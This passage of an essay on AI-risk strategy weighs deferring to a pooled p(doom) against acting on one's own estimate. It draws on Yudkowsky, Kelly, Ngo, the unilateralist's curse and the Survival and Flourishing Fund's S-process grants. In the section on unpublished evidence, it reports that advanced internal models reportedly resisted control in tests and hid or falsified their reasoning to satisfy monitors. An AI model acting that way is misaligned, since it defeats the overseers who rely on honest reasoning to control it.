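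The argument for deferring in that second case does not require equal weights. With F fixed, the gains from both kinds of work change linearly with the chance of catastrophe, so the choice depends only on the weighted average of the two estimates. (Critics of deference say a project's value does depend on who is right about the risk.) To stay above 50%, the researcher must give their own 60% at least four fifths of the weight and the pool's 10% the rest. If the pool has 99 peers, that means giving their own opinion at least as much weight as those of 396 peers combined.

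The requirement is hardly looser under Forethought's guess least favourable to flourishing work, which puts F at 10%. The break-even chance is then 47%, and the researcher would need to give their own estimate the weight of nearly 300 people's. A researcher who trusted their own judgement as much as the other 99 people's combined would arrive at 35%, and should still choose flourishing work in both cases.

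## The case for acting on one's own estimate

A researcher whose own estimate is 60%, when the pooled figure is about 10%, could justify keeping it by proving they are a better judge than the rest of the pool, but few people can prove that. Most defenders of acting on one's own estimate think such proof is unnecessary. They argue that how worried a person is should depend on the arguments about AI, regardless of how many people are on each side, and that people who adopt someone else's probability do worse work than people who understand the reasoning behind one. Some researchers also have reason to rely on their own estimate because they have seen evidence that the rest of the pool has not.

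### When experts deserve trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He agreed with some economics bloggers that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was badly wrong, and considered the objection that an amateur should look for hidden reasons why the bank was right. In his view, the answer depends on whether someone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. Someone who knows that Apple's shares are too cheap can buy them, and such buyers push the price up until the bargain is gone, so an amateur who disputes the price is probably wrong. Nobody could make a fortune by correcting the Bank of Japan, or by knowing better than a hospital's doctors or an academic field, so mistakes in these places can last for years.

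A pooled p(doom) resembles the central bank more than the share price, because pessimists cannot profit from correcting a pool that is too optimistic. A bet on catastrophe pays out when money is useless. This removes one reason to trust the pool, but not Lewis's main one, since averaging reduces error even if nobody is paid to guess correctly. Yudkowsky's test is also easy to abuse. He warns in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, that sloppy reasoners will find experts inadequate every time they look, whether or not the experts are.

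He also tries to show that modesty leads to absurd conclusions. As he reconstructs the modest argument, many people believe they reason unusually well, and most of them are wrong, so anyone who believes this should assume they are only as reliable as the average person who believes it and ignore whatever seems to set them apart. Dreamers often believe they are awake, so if a third of the moments in which people think they are awake occur in dreams, the same rule would make every reader of the book 33% confident of being asleep.

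Lewis doesn't have to accept so broad a rule, because people can answer his question, "How are you better?", by citing real differences between themselves and others. The dispute is about which differences count. Yudkowsky would count having studied probability theory and practised techniques against bias, and he expects people who have done so to outperform people who haven't. One reader challenged him to test this by entering a forecasting tournament. The challenge is fair, because results are better evidence of good judgement than training is, and people dispute Yudkowsky's own forecasting record.

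Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent about two months preparing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon thought they should improvise a class. When the script failed, he concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, because she had understood his reasons before disagreeing. After that, he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

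A researcher could keep a record of disagreements and defer to the people who have turned out to be right, even when they disagree with the community's median estimate. This is hard to do for AI catastrophe because there is no series of past results to check people against. The researcher could track predictions on nearer-term questions, such as how soon models will pass a certain test, but someone who predicts progress well may still misjudge the danger.

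### Evidence and opinion

The "steadfast view" is that a person can reasonably keep a conclusion even though an epistemic peer rejects it. Kelly (2006) defends a strong form of it in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. He says the argument from symmetry is made from the viewpoint of an onlooker who knows only that two equally good judges disagree, whereas the people in the dispute also know the arguments. If only one of them has weighed the arguments correctly, that is a relevant difference between them. They can still be equally good judges in general, just as one of two well-matched chess players can win a game without being the stronger player.

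Kelly illustrates the point with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has already predicted the choice. Philosophers disagree about it, but Kelly imagines a world with the same arguments in which everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to favour taking one box. A student who reads both sides carefully should not reach a different answer there just because the other readers did. The consensus would mean even less if a tyrant had killed everyone who favoured two boxes. In a milder case, if companies hired many of the most worried AI researchers and forbade them to answer a survey about the danger, the median estimate would fall even though the danger had not changed.

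Counting a peer's opinion may also mean counting the same evidence twice. An insurer who knows only that a driver is a teenager should charge more, because teenagers drive more recklessly on average. Once the insurer knows exactly how this teenager drives, age adds no further information. Similarly, a colleague's 10% estimate of AI catastrophe is informative to a researcher who hasn't heard the colleague's reasons. Kelly tentatively suggests that the estimate may add nothing once the researcher knows all of those reasons.

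Someone who has misjudged the evidence can make the same argument. Kelly accepts that the reasonable party is usually the one who has in fact judged the evidence correctly. Like his objection to averaging, this gives little guidance to the researcher whose estimate is 60%.

Kelly (2011) concedes more in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describing a mathematician who has a valid proof of a famous conjecture. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently declares it unsound. Kelly thinks she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's verdict should lower it a little, because a peer's opinion is evidence about whether she has made a mistake.

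Kelly still holds that the shared evidence counts alongside the peers' opinions. Suppose two peers put a claim at 0.8 and 0.2, and their shared evidence supports 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, so the evidence they started with has no further influence. Kelly argues that a forecaster's prediction of rain and a litmus strip turning red are both evidence because they reliably indicate how things are, so he sees no reason to count opinions and ignore other evidence. He thinks the peer at 0.8 should move further than the peer at 0.2.

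This later position does not help the researcher much. Kelly holds that peers' opinions count for more as the number of peers grows, until they swamp the original evidence and his view gives nearly the same answer as equal weights. The researcher has 99 peers, and the evidence about AI catastrophe is far from a proof. Unless the peers copied their opinions from one another, Kelly's view might justify an estimate somewhat above 10.5%, but with F at 50%, the researcher's estimate has to stay above 50% to favor survival work.

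### The costs of a borrowed number

A probability can be correct and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored many newcomers to AI risk work, lists the harms of adopting other people's opinions. He argues that someone who doesn't know the reasoning behind an opinion can neither act on it effectively nor revise it correctly when new evidence arrives.

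Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps: AI systems acquire harmful goals, and then their overseers fail to notice. One member of the pool gives the first step a probability of 20% and the second 50%. Another gives them 80% and 12.5%. Both therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. New experiments then convince everyone that overseers would fail half the time. The first member stays at 10%, while the second rises to 40%. A researcher who had adopted only the 10% figure would not know whether to keep it or raise it to 40%.

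Elga's answer to such problems is to believe what one's adviser would believe on learning the new evidence. But a researcher who doesn't know the adviser's reasons can't work that out, and has to wait for the community to revise its estimate. The community's 10% is also not enough to choose a project. It may be a reason to prefer one broad kind of work over another, but to choose between studying how models acquire goals and building better monitoring tools, the researcher needs some idea of where the danger comes from. Lewis's compromise, in which one works out the steps for oneself but takes the probability of each from others, would avoid much of this trouble.

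Benson-Tilsen also expects deference to weaken motivation. People are discouraged when they cannot fully see why their work is worthwhile. Those who defer also look for less new information, because what they find hardly matters if they are going to adopt someone else's conclusion.

With F at 50%, the pooled estimate favoured flourishing work over survival work by a factor of about nine. The researcher would have to lose nearly nine tenths of their effort to discouragement to cancel that advantage. If the factor were only 1.5, losing a third would be enough. People who know they work badly on problems that don't feel urgent to them therefore have a reason to follow their own estimate in close cases, even if they think the pooled one is more accurate.

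Most of the other drawbacks of deferring to a pooled estimate come from not understanding the reasons behind it, so they are arguments for learning those reasons. Someone who has learned them can use the pooled estimate to choose between work on survival and work on flourishing, then rely on their own understanding to do that work.

### Studying the questions first

In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen says he considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker about existential risk from AI, but thinks that deferring to him led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build artificial general intelligence. He uses his own career as an example. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the theory of rational choice, he gave them a technical justification. He wishes he had said that he worked on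 it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and also because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, replied that people had no need to defer to Yudkowsky, because anyone planning to spend a career on AI safety could first have become an expert on the main strategic questions. Dai thought several of Yudkowsky's judgements were obvious mistakes even at the time, including the belief that a small team could win a race to build advanced AI while also doing the work to make it safe.

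Benson-Tilsen answered that any one of these questions could take a career to master, and that people just starting out cannot master them all. He had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. Because some deference is unavoidable, he mainly wants people to admit it. If someone says "I think so because Yudkowsky does", a critic can argue with Yudkowsky, but if they say only that everyone thinks so, the critic has nobody to argue with. His sequel, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), adds that people who adjust a probability towards other people's should share the unadjusted one too, as Lewis recommends.

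The example counts more against following one admired person than against using a pooled estimate. A median of many opinions would have reduced Yudkowsky's influence, unless the others had already taken their opinions from him.

Dai's advice is easier to follow for the choice between survival and flourishing than for AI strategy as a whole, because the researcher needs to know only whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below the break-even point. *Tools for deferring gracefully* likewise advises people to leave a question open if they can decide what to do without answering it. If F is 10%, the researcher can leave the question open, since they would choose the same work whether the chance of catastrophe was 60% or 10%. If F is 50%, the two estimates lead to different choices, and a few months of study would be worthwhile because it would guide decades of work.

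One reader of *Dangers of deference* proposed a rough rule for when it is worth studying a question oneself. If a field has over 10,000 experts who are at least 95% sure of their claims, as with many medical questions, it makes sense to defer by default. If it has 100 experts who are about 60% sure, people should look at the evidence themselves. AI risk is closer to the second description, and its experts disagree with one another. The disagreement makes the pooled figure less authoritative, but it also shows that a careful person can study the question and still get it wrong.

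Studying therefore doesn't entitle the researcher to keep the 60%. Many members of the pool have studied too, and under the equal weight view, studying only qualifies the researcher to be counted alongside them. Dai's advice is most useful to people whose pool consists largely of survey respondents who never examined the arguments. Someone who has examined them could reasonably give those respondents less weight.

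### Evidence that staff cannot publish

Lewis's test for private evidence is to publish it and see whether experts change their minds. But many people with the most relevant evidence work for AI companies, which often do not let them publish it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

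An employee who has seen such tests has evidence that the pooled estimate does not yet reflect, unlike a researcher whose 60% rests on familiar arguments. Even Lewis would therefore let the employee go above the pooled estimate, though how far is less clear. Mills reported that some insiders think the companies can solve the control problem, while others want them to stop training new models entirely. If people who have seen the evidence disagree about it, the wider pool probably would too, so the employee should expect the average to rise by less than they would guess from their own alarm.

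Outsiders have to decide how much weight to give the beliefs of people whose evidence they can't see. Kelly accepts that another person's belief can stand in for evidence one lacks, so even on the steadfast view, outsiders have a reason to move towards the views of well-informed employees. But people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, and a belief that a model is unsafe to release is not a probability of existential catastrophe. Mills's report is therefore a good reason to raise a low estimate somewhat, but it doesn't provide a number to adopt.

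Employees' actions are harder to interpret than their statements. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain employee has seen alarming test results, and then the employee resigns. If a fifth of the staff who had seen such results would resign within a year, compared with a tenth of those who hadn't, the resignation raises the probability to 18%. If alarmed employees are just as likely as others to stay, because some of them want to fix the problem, the resignation is no evidence that the employee saw alarming results. Staying is equally ambiguous, since people with almost any p(doom) might remain for the salary or for the chance to make the models safer.

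In *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen warns that people imagine a belief that would explain someone's behaviour and then adopt it, although the person may never have held it. They can also be misled by behaviour meant for public relations. An outsider may be making both mistakes if they conclude that a company's models must be safe because they assume it would not train dangerous ones.

A change of mind is easier to interpret. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says the AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories began to shift in June. He attributed the shift to more persistent models and to capabilities that staff had observed in internal tests. By the economist's test, fears that grew after people saw new results deserve more weight than fears they had when they were hired. But Curran was describing his own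 acquaintances, and colleagues can alarm one another without new evidence.

Employees who cannot publish their evidence can sometimes show it to an outside reviewer. In March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing an unredacted version. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

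Reviews like these can be a small version of Lewis's test. If outside experts see the same evidence as an employee and become more worried, the employee has more reason to act on their own estimate.

Outsiders can also use the reviewer's verdict, but they should avoid counting the same bad news twice. Someone who expects a company's hidden evidence to be worse than its published evidence should already have raised their estimate. They should raise it again only if the review is worse than they expected, and lower it if the review is better.

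### The unilateralist's curse

The main objection to acting on one's own estimate is that sometimes it takes only one mistaken person to do harm. Imagine that several scientists know how to make a dangerous virus. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each scientist has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite and publishing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n scientists publishes is

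1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance that someone publishes rises from 5% with one scientist to 40% with 10, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50, even though each scientist is as careful and well-meaning as before.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position conform to the group more than they otherwise would, for example by discussing the decision, holding a vote or deferring to others. If the 20 scientists voted, each with an independent 5% chance of error, a majority would almost never wrongly favour publication.

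If the scientists cannot consult one another, each could demand a larger expected benefit before acting. Suppose their judgements of the benefit follow a normal distribution around the true, negative value, with standard deviation σ. If each has a 5% chance of judging the benefit to be positive, the true value is about −1.64σ. To bring the chance that any of the 20 publishes back down to 5%, each would have to publish only if they judged the benefit to be at least 1.15σ. They can follow this stricter rule without changing their own opinions about the virus.

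Most job choices are unlike the virus case. If a researcher wrongly chooses survival work, one person works on survival instead of flourishing. The mistake doesn't undo anyone else's work, and the researcher can change jobs later. When 20 people choose jobs, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, whereas one scientist's error is enough to release the virus.

The curse does apply to jobs in which one person's decision can commit everyone else. Someone who founds a company to build advanced AI safely may start a race they cannot stop. Dai accused Yudkowsky of a similar mistake, arguing that when he first planned to solve the problem by building safe AI, he did not take seriously enough that this would inspire others to build AI too. The curse can also apply to survival work. A campaigner convinced that catastrophe is near might commit a crime that discredits everyone else asking for regulation.

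An employee's decision to join an AI company rarely has such consequences, but once inside, the employee and thousands of colleagues may each be able to leak technical details of a dangerous model. Each of them should give a lot of weight to the fact that the others have not leaked them. Telling a reviewer or a reporter that the company is struggling to control its models is less dangerous, because it gives an attacker much less useful information. The unilateralist's curse also matters less where disclosure would do good, because the more people who could disclose, the more likely it is that somebody will.

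Funders face this problem more often than researchers do. An applicant turned down by nine funders needs only one more to say yes, so the money tends to come from whoever judges the project most favourably. The tenth funder can reasonably act on their own judgement if the worst outcome is a wasted grant. But if the project could do lasting damage, for example by spreading dangerous biological knowledge, they should find out why the other nine refused before funding it.

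## Combining recommendations instead of probabilities

A researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60% when their peers average 10% still has to decide what to work on. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Richard Ngo (2022) proposes combining decisions instead of probabilities. Under this "policy approach", a person works out what they should do if each worldview they take seriously were right, then compromises between those policies, for example by giving each policy a share of their money, without calculating an all-things-considered probability.

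Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, intends this for people who lack the time to merge the worldviews into one or don't understand the other side well enough to do it. He thinks people who average probabilities, as Lewis recommends, combine worldviews too early, before using each one to compare the options.

### When separate averages mislead

In an online discussion, Ngo gave the example of a person with a novel plan. The person thinks it has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. The person trusts both views equally. Averaging the probabilities gives 50%, averaging the payoffs gives $550, and multiplying the two gives an expected value of $275. But the plan's expected value is $900 on the person's own view and $10 on the experts' view, which average $455.

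The $275 is too low because the view with the higher chance of success also has the larger payoff, and averaging the two quantities separately ignores that connection. The same mistake can make an option look too good. Ngo imagines one worldview on which an applicant will probably get into MIT but regret going, and another on which they have almost no chance but would love it there. Suppose the chances are 90% and 2%, and attending would be worth −6 and +10 on some scale. The separate averages are 46% and +2, so applying seems to be worth +0.92. Multiplying within each worldview first gives expected values of −5.4 and +0.2, which average −2.6. Neither worldview supports putting much effort into the application.

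Ngo concluded that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions. The economist who had proposed judging a community by how it came by its beliefs disagreed. Suppose the corner of something is sticking out of the ground, and it could be a box of treasure or a huge boulder. The box would be easier to dig up, and only the box is worth digging up. The expected value of trying is

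P(treasure) × P(success | treasure) × value of treasure.

All of these can be all-things-considered probabilities. The person only has to estimate how likely success is, and what it would be worth, in each possible state of the world.

The same method gives the right answer for Ngo's plan. If each view has an even chance of being right, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 = $455. The averaged 50% chance of success is correct, but $550 is the wrong payoff to multiply it by. If the plan succeeds, the chance that the person's own view was right rises from 50% to 90%, so the expected payoff given success is $910, and half of that is $455.

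Ngo also suggested that defying a consensus often makes a person more likely to be wrong, but makes their plan more valuable if they are right, to a roughly equal degree. One reader objected that a pilot who tries a landing that 99% of pilots consider unreasonable may gain little by being right and lose everything by being wrong. How probability relates to value therefore depends on the details of each case.

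For flourishing work there is a reason to expect a connection. The value of a flourishing project is the chance of survival (S) times the amount by which the project would raise the value of a surviving future (F). People who think survival is unlikely may also think that the worlds that do survive will be too strange for today's work to help much. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to an optimistic and a pessimistic worldview:

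| Worldview | S | Gain in F | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Pessimistic | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.0055 | 0.00465 |

The flourishing project's average value is 0.00465, but multiplying the average S by the average gain in F gives 0.0033, which is 29% too low. Suppose a survival project of the same cost would raise S by four percentage points, and both worldviews put F at 10%. That project is worth 0.004, so a funder who averaged S and the gain in F separately would wrongly choose it over the flourishing project.

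For survival work, multiplying the average risk by the average F can instead overstate the gain from ending the risk. This happens if, as Forethought argues, a world in need of rescue is probably badly run.

So Ngo's example doesn't give the researcher at 60% a reason to ignore the pool. If the optimists in the pool also expect flourishing projects to achieve more, the correct calculation favours those projects more than one based on the pooled 10% would. But the researcher needs more than the pooled figure, because it doesn't include what the pool's members think each project would achieve.

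### Values without a common unit

Ngo anticipated the reply that people should average only the final expected values. He said few people who defer do this, and that averaging fails anyway when worldviews differ on what is valuable. The plan in his example was easy to assess because dollars were the measure of success in both worldviews.

A utility function represents a person's preferences with numbers, but the scale of those numbers is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by 1,000 doesn't change the person's choices, but it would give the person 1,000 times as much influence when the numbers are averaged with someone else's. Even with a shared unit, one worldview can determine the result. If someone gives a 1% chance to a view on which a certain project is a million times more valuable than anything else, that project ranks first in every comparison.

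A common remedy is to rescale each worldview's utilities so that they all have the same mean and variance across the options. Ngo objects that the result depends on how finely someone divides the options. "Travel to Paris this weekend" could be one option or several, such as going today by plane or tomorrow by train. Splitting it changes the variance, and therefore how much each worldview counts, although nothing about the trip has changed.

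Estimates of F have a similar problem, because people with different values disagree about which future is best. One person may think the best future contains vast numbers of happy digital minds, while another thinks digital minds have no moral value and wants a free and varied human civilisation. Averaging their estimates of F treats those two futures as equally valuable. That may be a fair compromise, but no fact about AI makes it correct, and the economist's method doesn't provide a way to convert one person's scale of value into the other's either.

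Ngo instead imagines a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to the weight a person gives that worldview. Delegates spread their votes over possible policies, and the chance that a policy wins is proportional to its votes. They can also trade, so a delegate who cares mostly about AI safety research could give up influence over a funder's other grants in return for more say over its AI safety budget. Because the delegates bargain over actions, no one has to convert one delegate's values into another's.

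This kind of bargaining tends to divide resources. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* argues that internal bargaining between moral views would justify something like spreading money across worldviews. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting each moral view's stakes by the probability that it is right, instead pushes towards a fanatical focus on the long-term future.

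Delegates must understand one another's worldviews to bargain well, but the policy approach is for people who lack that understanding. Delegates might also make threats. Ngo concedes that he has no formal method for finding the best bargain, but he thinks people's intuitive sense of a fair compromise is good enough for making a few decisions in good faith.

Another alignment researcher thought Ngo's approach was a mistake because it takes each worldview as a whole without examining the reasoning inside it. On this view, most worldviews yield strong predictions about only a few things and rarely conflict. Suppose that on one worldview, nobody can meet all the conditions for solving alignment at once, and on another, ordinary problem-solving usually works and will work here too. Both may have yielded good predictions in other areas, so the sensible response is to find out which of them stops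 applying to alignment, and why. Ngo agreed that examining the reasoning is better when a person can do it. But a researcher choosing a job this year has to decide before that dispute is settled.

### How much weight each worldview gets

Ngo would weight each worldview in the parliament by how useful its advice has been, which can differ from how accurate its predictions are. He imagines a futurist who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress, but whose advice is useless because the futurist also thinks individuals can't affect the future. Similarly, the rule "don't believe extreme claims" is right far more often than it is wrong, but following it could be disastrous if an extreme claim about AI turns out to be true.

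Good advice is harder to recognise than good forecasting. People may draw advice about a dozen careers from a worldview, but someone who enters only one of them never learns how the others would have gone. Ngo expects that in practice people will mostly use predictions as a proxy for the quality of advice. He would give more credit for predictions that were novel and pointed in the right direction than for well-calibrated probabilities. If someone's advice would be the same at a 50% or a 90% chance of some new technology, overconfidence about that chance does little harm. But near the break-even chance of catastrophe, a modest error in a probability can reverse the advice, so calibration matters more for choosing between survival and flourishing work than Ngo's argument implies.

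Ngo and a fellow AI researcher also disagreed about how much the weights matter. Ngo thought they matter little, because people have so many options that worldviews seldom compete for the same ones. The other researcher replied that acting on any worldview takes money and time, so cutting a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 takes a fifth of all resources away from it. Ngo's point applies to easy precautions, which a pessimist can adopt without much disruption to an optimist's plans. But grant money spent on alignment research can't also fund work on the rights of digital minds, so a disagreement over whose probability to trust becomes a disagreement over how to divide the budget.

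### Budgets and careers

Money is easy to share among worldviews because each one's supporters can buy what they value most first, so half a budget usually achieves more than half of what the whole budget would. If value rises with the square root of spending, half the money buys 71% of the benefit. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, spreads its grants across worldviews for a related reason: it finds several of them plausible.

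Spreading money can sacrifice expected value if one project is far better than the rest. Ngo says that giving a worldview even 1% of one's resources means acting as if its favourite projects were about as valuable as everyone else's, which he considers an advantage. *The train to crazy town*, an essay on acting under this kind of uncertainty, argues that putting everything into whatever has the highest expected value may suit an ideal agent but is too risky for the rest of us. A funder who trusts their own estimates of S and F has less need to spread money as protection against that risk than one who suspects the whole model could be wrong.

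A career is much harder to divide. Someone who splits each week evenly between alignment and space law may become expert in neither. For such decisions, Ngo suggests that each worldview's delegate allocate its weight among areas according to how important it considers them, and that the person follow, in each area, the worldview whose delegate allocated the most weight to it. He prefers assigning whole areas rather than single decisions, because a person who followed a different worldview at each step would act incoherently.

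This procedure will often lead a researcher to act on their own worldview, because it is the one they understand well enough to act on. Ngo is most enthusiastic about people acting on their own strong worldviews, and thinks deference should play a much smaller part in choosing work than in allocating money. This gives the researcher a practical reason to act on the 60% estimate, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate. The researcher could also make smaller concessions to other views, for example by doing survival work but avoiding projects that optimists think would do serious harm.

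### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking programme funded by Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, uses a procedure much like the one Ngo describes. The fund calls it the S-process, short for "simulation process". By the fund's account, grant evaluators, called recommenders, first draw a curve for each applicant that shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. A curve might start high because the first $200,000 would let a group hire its main researcher, then fall because more money would only pay for extra travel. The recommenders then choose topics for discussion by approval voting, argue about them, and revise their curves.

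Tallinn draws curves too, but his show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend. On each turn, the recommender's next dollars go to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves. If earlier turns have paid for the researcher, the applicant's next dollar counts for less. Tallinn can adjust the amounts afterward.

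During the turns, only the relative heights of a recommender's curves matter, so a recommender who multiplied every value by 1,000 would direct the same amount of money to the same places. Someone who thinks one project is a million times better than the others can still spend only their own share on it. The process therefore avoids comparing one worldview's utilities with another's, but only because Tallinn has decided how much to trust each recommender.

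In 2025, the process recommended $34.33 million in grants, with 12 recommenders split across three tracks, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The six in the main track directed $14.97 million. The three in the freedom track, which focuses on ways to prevent concentrations of authority, directed $13.99 million, and the three in the fairness track, which focuses on ways to use AI to empower the disempowered, directed $1.8 million. The remaining $3.58 million came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated thirteenth participant based on the average of everyone's curves, scaled to give each person equal influence.

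The results for five applicants show how differently individual enthusiasm and average opinion can direct money:

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
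| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Forethought | $66,000 | $6,000 | $17,000 | $14,000 | $103,000 |

At most three people directed 97% of the money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, although most of that grant depends on other donors matching it. None of that money came from the synthetic mean. An averaged panel might still have funded the institute, because the mean's turns to allocate money are interspersed with those of other recommenders, who may already have met the institute's most valuable needs. FAR AI, which does technical safety research, got nearly three quarters of its money from the mean.

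An averaged p(doom) would make it much harder for a minority to have any effect. Suppose one of the 12 recommenders puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and the other 11 put it at 20%. The average is 26%. With F at 10%, and if neglectedness and tractability cancel, a funder who used the average to choose one kind of work would choose flourishing. If the 12 directed equal shares instead, the pessimist could still send about $2.9 million of the 2025 total to survival work. A lone optimist among pessimists would have the same protection. (A funder with a single probability might also support both kinds of work, if the best projects of one kind ran out of good uses for money.)

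The curves also contain information about individual projects, which a p(doom) does not. A recommender who thinks catastrophe is likely may still rate a particular alignment group poorly, and one who expects survival may think a certain flourishing project is hopeless. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* explains that because the curves extend beyond the actual budget, the Survival and Flourishing Fund could rerun the 2025 simulation with an extra $5 million and show other donors where more money would go.

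### Where the process can fail

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process was designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender is excited to fund. This can produce a result that every recommender thinks is worse than an available alternative. Suppose three recommenders can each direct $1 million, and every project costs $1 million. Each recommender has a favourite that they rate at 9 and the other two rate at 0. There are also three projects that everyone rates at 4. If the recommenders take turns and each funds their own favourite, the funded projects' ratings add up to 9 for each recommender. If they had funded the three projects that everyone rates at 4, the total would have been 12 for each.

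Ngo's negotiating delegates would make that deal, but recommenders who only take turns would not. In practice, the recommenders can notice the problem during their discussions, and the synthetic mean directs some money to projects with broad support. In 2025 it determined the allocation of about a tenth of the total.

Favouring enthusiasm also exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse, since one mistaken recommender can be enough to get a harmful project funded. Colleagues can argue against the project, and Tallinn can remove the grant at the end, but both safeguards depend on somebody spotting the danger in time.

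Recommenders can also misstate their values. One who expects a colleague to fund a project can rate it low and spend the money elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been a recommender four times, thinks people can game the process somewhat, but only in ways that others would notice. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes lack of time as a more pressing problem. The 2026 round had over 200 applications, and the fund expected about 30 hours of work from each recommender, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more time than that, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was clearly breaking down. Curves drawn in a hurry may reflect an applicant's reputation more than a recommender's worldview, in which case the process preserves less of the recommenders' real disagreement than it seems to.

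The process also cannot represent a worldview that nobody on the panel holds. According to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026), a call for applications by a 2026 recommender, Tallinn's first priority is the risk of extinction from AI. Forethought, which makes the main case for flourishing work, received 0.3% of the money in 2025. It may not have needed much more, but a panel of people worried about extinction would probably have produced a similar result however carefully they drew their curves.

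The fund has tried to widen the range of views by reserving places for them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that it created the freedom and fairness tracks in 2024 and gave each its own recommenders. For 2026 it added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million planned for each. But a place on the panel does not guarantee influence. In 2025 the fund expected the first two tracks to direct $2–4 million each, yet the freedom recommenders directed nearly eight times as much as the fairness recommenders.

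Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, applies the S-process to many funders at once, so the shares no longer depend on one person. Each funder can choose which evaluators to follow, and evaluators can ignore applications outside the areas they know. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, according to the platform's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. Funders giving away $3 million and $1 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 respectively towards a $400,000 project. A donor who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could follow evaluators who favour work on flourishing, without persuading Tallinn or anyone else to change their p(doom).

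## Choosing by comparative advantage and by what others already do

Dividing a budget among worldviews doesn't settle who should do which kind of work. Some people would decide this by comparative advantage instead of by anyone's estimate of the risk. Each person would take the job that means giving up the least other valuable work, given what others are already doing. Forethought leans toward this approach for careers because it thinks the ideal portfolio includes a lot of both survival and flourishing work.

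MacAskill wants people and money to spread into more areas. He emphasises AI character, the personality and dispositions of AI models. He considers it one of the most important and most neglected influences on the future, according to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of a 2026 interview. Forethought also suggests starting on small, present-day versions of later problems. For example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for resources beyond the solar system.

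### A pessimist and an optimist

Suppose that in a year a pessimist about AI could produce 10 units of survival work or 8 of flourishing work, and an optimist could produce 6 of survival work or 2 of flourishing work. If both follow their beliefs, the pessimist works on survival and the optimist on flourishing, and they produce 10 units of survival work and 2 of flourishing work. If they swap, they produce 6 units of survival work and 8 of flourishing work.

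The pessimist is better at both jobs, but gives up 0.8 units of flourishing work for every unit of survival work. The optimist gives up only a third of a unit, so the optimist has the comparative advantage in survival work. If the optimist takes the survival job and the pessimist takes the flourishing job, they lose four units of survival work and gain six of flourishing work. This swap is better unless a unit of survival work is worth more than 1.5 units of flourishing work.

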